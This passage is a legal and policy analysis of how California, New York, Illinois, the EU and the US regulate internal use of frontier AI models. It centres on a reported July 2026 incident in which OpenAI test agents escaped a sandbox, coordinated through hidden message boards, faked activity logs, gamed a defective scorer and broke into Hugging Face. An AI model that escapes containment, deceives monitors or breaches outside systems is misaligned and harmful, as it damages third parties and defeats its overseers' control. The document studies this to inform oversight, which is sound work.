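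The revenue test makes a developer's duties depend partly on its sales. A well-funded laboratory that trains very large models and sells nothing would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to give the state a safety framework or an account of its internal use. Its models could still be as dangerous as those of a company with products. The test spares start-ups a burden, but it is based on what a company earns from AI, and a developer that keeps its best models in-house may earn little.

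A second gap is in timing, because the statute defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. Under a literal reading, a snapshot taken a third of the way through a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP isn't yet a frontier model, although its developer is already a frontier developer. This matters less for the most worrying snapshots, which usually come late in training, than for a small model that becomes highly capable through better methods and may never pass the threshold. The law encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

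Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Use by the developer's own staff isn't deployment, because no third party receives the model. Giving outsiders access primarily to develop or evaluate the model isn't deployment either, so a company can send an unreleased model to a safety institute without triggering the duties that come with release. Supplying the model to a partner to find flaws in the partner's own software probably is deployment, even if only fifty organisations have access, because the partner benefits from the model as an ordinary user would.

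The main duty that applies only at deployment is publishing a transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer does not have to publish this report for a model it never deploys.

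| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When it applies | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Before and after deployment | The public, with redactions |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
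| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

### The duties that reach internal use

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it applies whether or not the model has been released. Several of the law's duties use this definition.

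The published framework is the most important of these. A large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders or its own staff. The law doesn't set a standard for any of this, but it does require a company to follow the methods it has written down (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

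This design makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they promise. If a framework commits the company to run four named tests before its agents get permission to launch training runs, the Attorney General can check whether it ran them. A company that writes only that it considers a range of evidence can hardly breach its framework. Competitors, researchers and journalists can criticise a vague framework because it is public, but the statute doesn't let the state reject it.

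The second duty is to send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The word "any" ties the duty to assessments the company actually makes, and the company's own framework sets when it makes them. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and within the Office only staff who specifically need the information may see them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives developers a secure portal for filing these summaries and incident reports.

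METR estimates that companies' internal models are on average only about two months ahead of their public ones, so a model could go from first use by staff to release in the three months between summaries. The schedule works better for a model that stays in-house for a year, when the state has no other regular source of information.

SB 53 requires reports on four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
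- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

California's incident reporting rules cover internal use, and the report form must ask about it. But three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm that has already happened. If a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, must report a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days, according to METR's comparison of these laws.

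The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of these incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger. METR adds that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. For internal models, this may be the most useful protection because staff are often the only people who know what a model did.

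### What "extensively" leaves to the company

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a review before internal deployment, but the statute does not define "extensively".

"Extensive" use could refer to how many employees use the model, how much computing power it consumes, how many tasks it does, or what it has permission to do. These measures can give different results. Three thousand employees asking a model to tidy their emails would be extensive use by headcount, but fairly harmless. Five researchers directing several thousand copies of a model that write and run experiments around the clock would be very few users, yet this is the kind of AI R&D automation that most concerns safety researchers. A company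 that counted only users would review the first case and could skip the second.

Gradual adoption is another difficulty. A research team might start with one snapshot, share it with a neighbouring team and then replace it with a better one, without anyone making a decision that looks like a launch. The statute ties the review to "the decision" to use a model extensively, so a company that never makes such a decision can argue that the review isn't due yet.

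This argument has limits, because "extensively" qualifies only the review. The separate duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state summaries of any assessments, apply even if only one team uses the model. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally in favour of its purposes, so it would be hard to defend counting thousands of autonomous agents as light use. And if a company defines the word in its own framework, it must follow that definition until it publishes a new one.

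No agency is responsible for defining "extensively". The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "deploy" or "extensively". A court could interpret "extensively" if the Attorney General sued, but the Attorney General would first have to learn that a company had used a model heavily without a review. Even then, the statute requires a review but doesn't specify its outcome. A company that found serious risks and went ahead would break the law only if it had promised otherwise in its own framework.

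The Californian company from the previous section, which uses an unreleased model to design its successor, has more duties under SB 53 than under the EU AI Act. If it is large enough, it must publish a framework that covers this use and report to the state on the risks it assesses, even if it has no staff in Europe and never puts a model on sale.

### New York before and after its amendment

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

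The 2025 text addressed internal use more directly than California's law does. Its definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, except for training or developing it, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law. The text required a large developer to have a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before deploying a model, and prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Using a model internally as an agent to maintain the company's software would have counted as deployment. The exception clearly covered dangerous capability tests. It's less clear that it covered using a model to develop its successor, since the exception for development applied only to the model being used.

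The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to replace the thresholds based on computing costs with a $500 million revenue test, lower the penalties and create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer under the amended Act publishes its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. METR finds the rest of the law very similar to SB 53, except that New York requires a more detailed framework and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

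For internal use, the exchange removes the ban on using a model that poses an unreasonable risk. But the California approach requires a framework that covers internal use generally, with no exemption for evaluation or for research, where much of the danger lies.

The 2025 text also contained the clearest university exemption in any of these laws. Accredited colleges and universities didn't count as large developers "to the extent" that they engaged in academic research. This wording limited the exemption to research, so a university that trained a model under a commercial contract couldn't rely on its status alone. Another clause covered models that left the university. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties from then on.

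This clause stops a company from keeping the exemption when it buys an exempt model outright. It doesn't clearly cover a licence, or a joint project in which the university keeps some rights while its partner uses the model every day. It also doesn't address the period before the transfer, when the university might hold dangerous weights under weaker security than a frontier company's.

SB 53 has no university exemption, and so far universities haven't needed one, because their training runs are far below 10^26 FLOP. The revenue test wouldn't exempt large research universities, which can easily take in more than $500 million a year. If computing costs keep falling, a university could one day have the same duties in California as OpenAI, while its research remained exempt under New York's 2025 wording.

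New York also, in effect, requires large developers to register. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a duty to file disclosures, name responsible contacts and pay towards the cost of administering the law. A register gives the state a list of companies to question, which is useful when the state cannot see their models.

Whether the Act covers a model used only in-house depends on the model's connection to New York, which two law firms describe differently. Wiley writes that the Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that it covers developers who make their models available there. If a company's engineers in Manhattan work with an unreleased model, Wiley's description covers it, but Davis Wright Tremaine's may not. Neither description covers the model if only staff in San Francisco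 use it. A developer with offices in both cities could avoid the question by not giving its New York staff access to internal models, much as a company could withhold an internal system from its European staff.

### Illinois and the first mandatory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to METR.

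Because the Act closely follows California's definitions, starting a sufficiently large training run should be enough to make a company a frontier developer covered by the Act. According to METR, a large developer may not "operate" a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day if it does. Developing a model doesn't appear to trigger this filing duty by itself. "Operate" is wider than "deploy" because a company can operate a model for its own staff without giving it to anyone else. Running a model only on California servers for California staff would probably not count as operating it in Illinois.

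The Act's main addition is an annual audit. Every large developer must hire an independent third party to examine whether it has complied with the duties on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on its findings. The developer must provide whatever the audit reasonably needs, but it may insist on security measures such as review on its own premises. The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the rules, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

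METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor checks whether the company followed the required processes, not whether its models are safe. If a framework requires little for internal use, a company can meet those requirements and receive a clean report. Even so, an outsider with access to internal records could discover that staff had been running an unreleased model for months without the promised review. SB 53 alone doesn't give anyone outside the company the right to check for this.

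A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. It isn't obvious how to count that period for a model that no third party ever receives, which suggests that the drafters had released models in mind.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

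### SB 53's first year

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident themselves. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI in November.

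SB 53's exclusion covers only deception of the developer, and only within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's report, which said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so the state could have argued that the exclusion didn't cover this deception. It would also have had to show that the deception subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring and demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Office didn't take that view, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

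Other incidents fell below the threshold. Kyla Guru of Anthropic testified at the same hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). It found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic told the affected organisations and brought in an outside reviewer. SB 53 required none of these steps, and a company that had never searched its logs wouldn't have broken the reporting rule.

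Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. The June 2024 version of the bill supports him fairly well. It required a report within 72 hours when a model acted autonomously other than at a user's request, or when technical controls failed critically. In either case, the event had to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but no one had to have been injured. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in raised the risk of mass casualties or of $500 million in damage.

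There is little public evidence on whether companies follow the rest of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents isn't due until January 2027. That report will contain little if every incident stays below the threshold.

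In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a review of how to implement SB 53. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that risks that had been hypothetical a year earlier had become documented concerns, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. They call the law a critical first step that shouldn't be the last, and write that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. The review is mainly a guide to choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be, and it doesn't show that the law has made internal use safer.

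The penalties give companies only a modest reason to comply. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be liable, though several violations could add up. For a first offence, SB 1047 would have allowed 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. That is about $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, and much more for current frontier models. SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones must report incidents too, but they face no civil penalty under that clause if they don't.

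### Arguments for and against relying on disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws point out that legislators know much less about frontier AI than the companies do. The American Enterprise Institute's report on the three states, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later policy will need. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait.

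The argument is somewhat persuasive for internal use in particular. A detailed rule written in 2025 about how employees may use AI agents would probably have been out of date by the time it applied. A disclosure law such as SB 53 also lets a company train a model with dangerous abilities, test it with its safeguards off and study the results without asking permission, as long as the company follows its own published plan. Companies may also be more candid in confidential reports than in public ones.

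Critics answer that disclosure is useful only if someone can check it. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The objection about verification is strongest for internal deployment. Thousands of outsiders test a released model and publish what they find, which gives the public a rough check on the company's claims, but a model used only inside the company gets no such testing.

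Disclosure can inform better laws only if the important facts reach the government. In July 2026 they did because the companies chose to publish them. A disclosure law could address this problem without becoming a licensing system by requiring reports of serious near misses and letting an independent auditor see internal records. The Illinois audit is a step toward this.

California has also begun to build an audit system, through two laws signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

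Newsom's government has since moved closer to the design he vetoed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures, and led to recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these include safety standards set by the state, power to order an emergency shutdown, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Training would then trigger the requirements, as it would have under SB 1047, and a company could no longer decide for itself when its internal use was extensive enough to need a review.

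Most of these proposals need legislation. Wolffe (2026) reported on 2 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, that Newsom was planning another executive order so that agencies could prepare for new AI rules before lawmakers pass them. Moses points out that California statutes usually take effect in the January after they pass. Without an urgency clause, a bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, when Illinois's audit duty also begins.

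## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is a hard case for the exemptions because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than selling them, and never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking.

### From the first warnings to disclosure

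OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes the testing as routine. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off its usual filters against hacking. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems.

The first warning signs had come two months earlier, during training:

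| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it can't complete offline tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other messages through a shared internal service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which staff trace to a hacking evaluation. They let it continue |
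| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service. They take it offline and add restrictions |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to connect the company's agents with the break-in |
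| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they were first able to run code on one Hugging Face machine. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to customers of other online services.

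OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand that agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

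METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the days around the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

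Because of a defect in the benchmark, many of the agents had tasks with no solution, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They weren't trying to harm Hugging Face for its own sake, but agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

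OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the events of May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents that they describe as often unreliable do much of the reading. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked some entries on a small scale. A regulator who asked for the same logs would face the same problem.

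The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells. The other was what OpenAI calls an "internal-only research model", which a few staff used for research. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had "the broadest confirmed role" and carried out the main series of break-ins at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 agents repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private data.

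### What applied during the evaluation

Evaluating an unreleased model appears to be exempt testing under Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. Measuring a model's hacking ability in a sandbox, to find out which safeguards it needs, is a clear example of the testing this provision exempts.

OpenAI never intended to market the internal-only model, so on a literal reading, all work on it happens "before" marketing and the exemption never ends. A court could instead decide that the exemption covers only products on their way to market. A regulator would gain little from that ruling, because the Act's main duties for models still begin with marketing. The separate exclusion for scientific research is also doubtful here, because training a model to be persistent and cooperative is as useful for the next commercial agent as it is for science.

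GPT-5.6, by contrast, was already on the market, so OpenAI can't describe a new test of it as testing before marketing, unless the tested version counts as a separate model. Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI therefore probably had duties concerning GPT-5.6, while the other, more active model in the evaluation was probably exempt.

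California's SB 53 has no research exemption, so OpenAI had to follow its published safety framework throughout. The law may also have required a review, depending on whether OpenAI used the research model "extensively", a term the law doesn't define. Few people at OpenAI used the model, but METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

### Whether contact with outside systems ends the exemption

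The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. By 11 July, OpenAI's agents were acting on real systems, so the exemption might seem to have ended.

The definition covers only tests meant to gather data outside a simulation, so it is harder than it seems to argue that the evaluation qualifies. OpenAI intended a simulation and wasn't trying to learn how its agents would perform against Hugging Face. A lawyer for OpenAI could compare the escape to a leak from a chemistry laboratory, which doesn't turn the experiment into a field trial.

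That defence depends on what the company knew. An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in late May, and on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. A developer that knows its test agents can reach outside systems and keeps running them is arguably accepting real-world conditions. In OpenAI's favour, it had shut down the compromised service and added restrictions before it resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents then used a previously unknown flaw.

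Another argument is that an exemption for testing covers only the test. Breaking into another company isn't part of measuring a model in a sandbox, so the break-in would not be exempt even if the evaluation was. This seems the better reading, because other EU law still applies to exempt research, which suggests that the legislators didn't mean to protect everything that happens during an experiment.

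But losing an exemption doesn't by itself create a duty. If the Act's rules on models apply only to models on the market, a regulator who shows that the Article 2(8) exemption doesn't apply still needs a provision that covers the internal-only model. The regulator could rely on the argument from internal use, but only if OpenAI had put a system containing the model into service in the Union. Damage to a server in Europe wouldn't be enough, because attacking a server there isn't supplying a system for use there.

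Anthropic's three break-ins raise the same question. Its test environments were accidentally connected to the internet, so the tests were never fully simulated, although Anthropic believed they were. They come somewhat closer to the definition of real-world testing than OpenAI's tests, because no agent had to get past a barrier to reach the internet. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, did not intend to gather data from real targets.

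The table sets out the most probable position at each moment:

| Moment | EU AI Act: internal-only model | EU AI Act: GPT-5.6 | California's SB 53 | General criminal and liability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay inside the evaluation | Probably exempt | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Framework applies, no incident report due | No outside victim |
| Agents reach outside systems | Exemption doubtful, but no clear duty applies | The same duty, with evidence of a possible breach | Framework applies, no incident report due unless someone is hurt | Applies, but crimes usually require intent |
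| After discovery | Report due only if the Act covers the model | Report due if the incident was "serious" | State official testified that the incident was below the threshold | Victims can sue for losses |

### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. Foo (2026) quotes officials as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. OpenAI's report doesn't prove that the law required one. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A cautious company therefore has good reason to file one even when it doubts that the law requires it.

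The duty in Article 55 is to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

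Only the last of these fits the break-in at all well, and only if stolen code and compromised servers count as damaged property. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. The Code of Practice's five-day rule for serious security breaches is clearer, but it can't apply to a model that the Act doesn't cover.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable could depend on which models happen to be involved. Because GPT-5.6, one of the two models in the attack, was commercial, the AI Office could point to a provider, a model and duties that the Act recognises. If OpenAI had run the same evaluation with only the research model, it could have argued that the Act didn't apply, even though Hugging Face could have suffered nearly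 all the same damage. Constantin similarly says that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack.

On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on another internal-only model, from the same family as OpenAI's later Astra, gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Constantin reports that agents inside OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. If this had been the only event, it would have involved no commercial model and no outside victim, but it would still have mattered to anyone trying to judge whether OpenAI could control its agents.

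### The RubyGems incident

A case made public in September 2026 suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

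OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws. If that is right, there was no serious harm and probably no duty to report. The company also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers from the two cases that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

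The inference is reasonable, but the definition is also part of the problem. It is based on the harm an incident caused, while the RubyGems episode would have been most useful as a warning. OpenAI's agents were already learning to communicate and get online in May, and a report then would have given the AI Office about two months' notice before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI would first have had to notice what its agents had done, and in this case outsiders made it public.

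### The AI Office's requests and the prospect of a formal case

Accounts differ on who received the AI Office's requests for information and when, mainly because they describe different rounds. The first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients across the US, Europe and Asia. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives that number for companies asked about copyright, and reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission hadn't asked every provider about security.

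In August, the Commission did not say who had received its requests. In October, Virkkunen told news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). This is probably why some reports date the requests to October.

Uuk wrote in November that the Commission had also asked the two companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates similar requests to October. The two accounts are consistent if the companies received general questions about security in late August and questions about the incidents in the autumn, though the exact date of the later questions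 remains unclear.

The requests go beyond released products. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, they cover whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This question concerns the stage at which both companies' incidents took place. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, which it found insufficient.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers told the outlet that the Act does not cover testing because of the research exemption. But Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, despite the exemption.

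The Commission's theory is fairly strong for GPT-5.6, because Article 55 expressly includes risks from development. The theory also fits the Commission's list of systemic risks, which according to Fortune (2026) includes loss of control and "cyber offense". The lawyers have the better argument for the internal-only model. The Commission would therefore have a better chance of winning if it built its case on GPT-5.6 and used the internal-only model as evidence of how OpenAI managed risk generally. OpenAI would reply that this indirectly applies the Act to an exempt model.

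Another problem is that the European Commission could enforce the duties for the most advanced models only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in, although providers have had to comply with them since 2 August 2025. The Commission can ask about the break-in, but a fine would be easier to defend if it were for weaknesses in risk management that continued into August.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for inadequate safeguards. A formal decision would give the courts their first chance to rule on how far the testing exemption extends.

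### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

That allegation doesn't depend on SB 53. Under general liability law, a company can be liable for failing to guard against harm it should have foreseen, whether or not it had released the product. To win a claim under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own published framework, made a false statement or failed to file something the law required. A claim about a missing incident report would be awkward after the state official's testimony in August.

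Both the state and OpenAI could cite the company's technical report in court. The alerts of May and June support the state's case that the company could have foreseen an escape. OpenAI, however, describes the agents' actions as unintended and reports no effect on its customers' data. Before resuming the tests, it had also fixed the weaknesses it knew of. A court would have to decide whether those fixes were enough for a company that had just seen its agents take over an internal service.

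### What general law covers, and when

Criminal hacking laws have no exemption for AI research. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems both apply to unauthorised access, whether the tool is a commercial product or a laboratory prototype. But they are written for human intruders and generally require that someone gained access intentionally. An AI agent can't be a defendant, and no published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to rely on what staff knew and tolerated, and carelessness usually isn't enough for these offences.

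Negligence would be easier to prove. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused its losses, such as the cost of investigating the break-in and rebuilding its systems. OpenAI's intentions would matter much less than the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

Product liability is less useful here because it, too, often applies only once a product is on the market. The EU's new product liability directive covers products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault, but it compensates only individuals. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that it never marketed the product or put it into service. A company harmed by an internal-only model would therefore have to rely on other law.

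Liability law can still influence conduct in advance, since a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The incentive is weaker when victims can't trace the damage to its source. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in without naming OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI's staff found evidence that their agents might be responsible. They confirmed the link partly because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. If the records had been less complete, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

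Courts can also order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but a claimant must first know about the danger. Between 8 May and 10 July, OpenAI had several warnings that its agents were getting past their limits. Hugging Face had no losses to claim for and no way of knowing it was at risk. During those two months, only a law that required OpenAI to report near misses or meet a containment standard could have involved anyone outside the company.

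## US federal rules: from reporting training runs to testing before release

For about a year, the US federal government required companies to report large training runs, including planned ones. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. It is the clearest American example of a duty that began at training. Since June 2026, the Trump administration has instead asked developers to let it test their most capable models shortly before release. Congress has passed no law on frontier models, although members have proposed several.

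### Reports on training, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown they intended to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, even if safeguards kept ordinary users from using its dangerous abilities. Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA.

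A company had to report its current and planned training and the security around it. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it protected them from theft, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes a million seconds, or just under 12 days. The cluster reports would therefore have helped officials notice a company that could train a covered model but hadn't reported one.

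The order had no exemption for research. A company that trained a model above the threshold had to report it on the same terms whether it sold the model or kept it for its own staff.

Biden could act without a new statute because of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry towards national defence. Its section 705 allows the government to demand information about what industry can produce, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The section only covers collecting information, so the reporting duty would not have let Commerce delay a training run, even if it had learned that a company was about to train a dangerous model with poor security. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise a new technology. No court ruled on the objection before the order ended.

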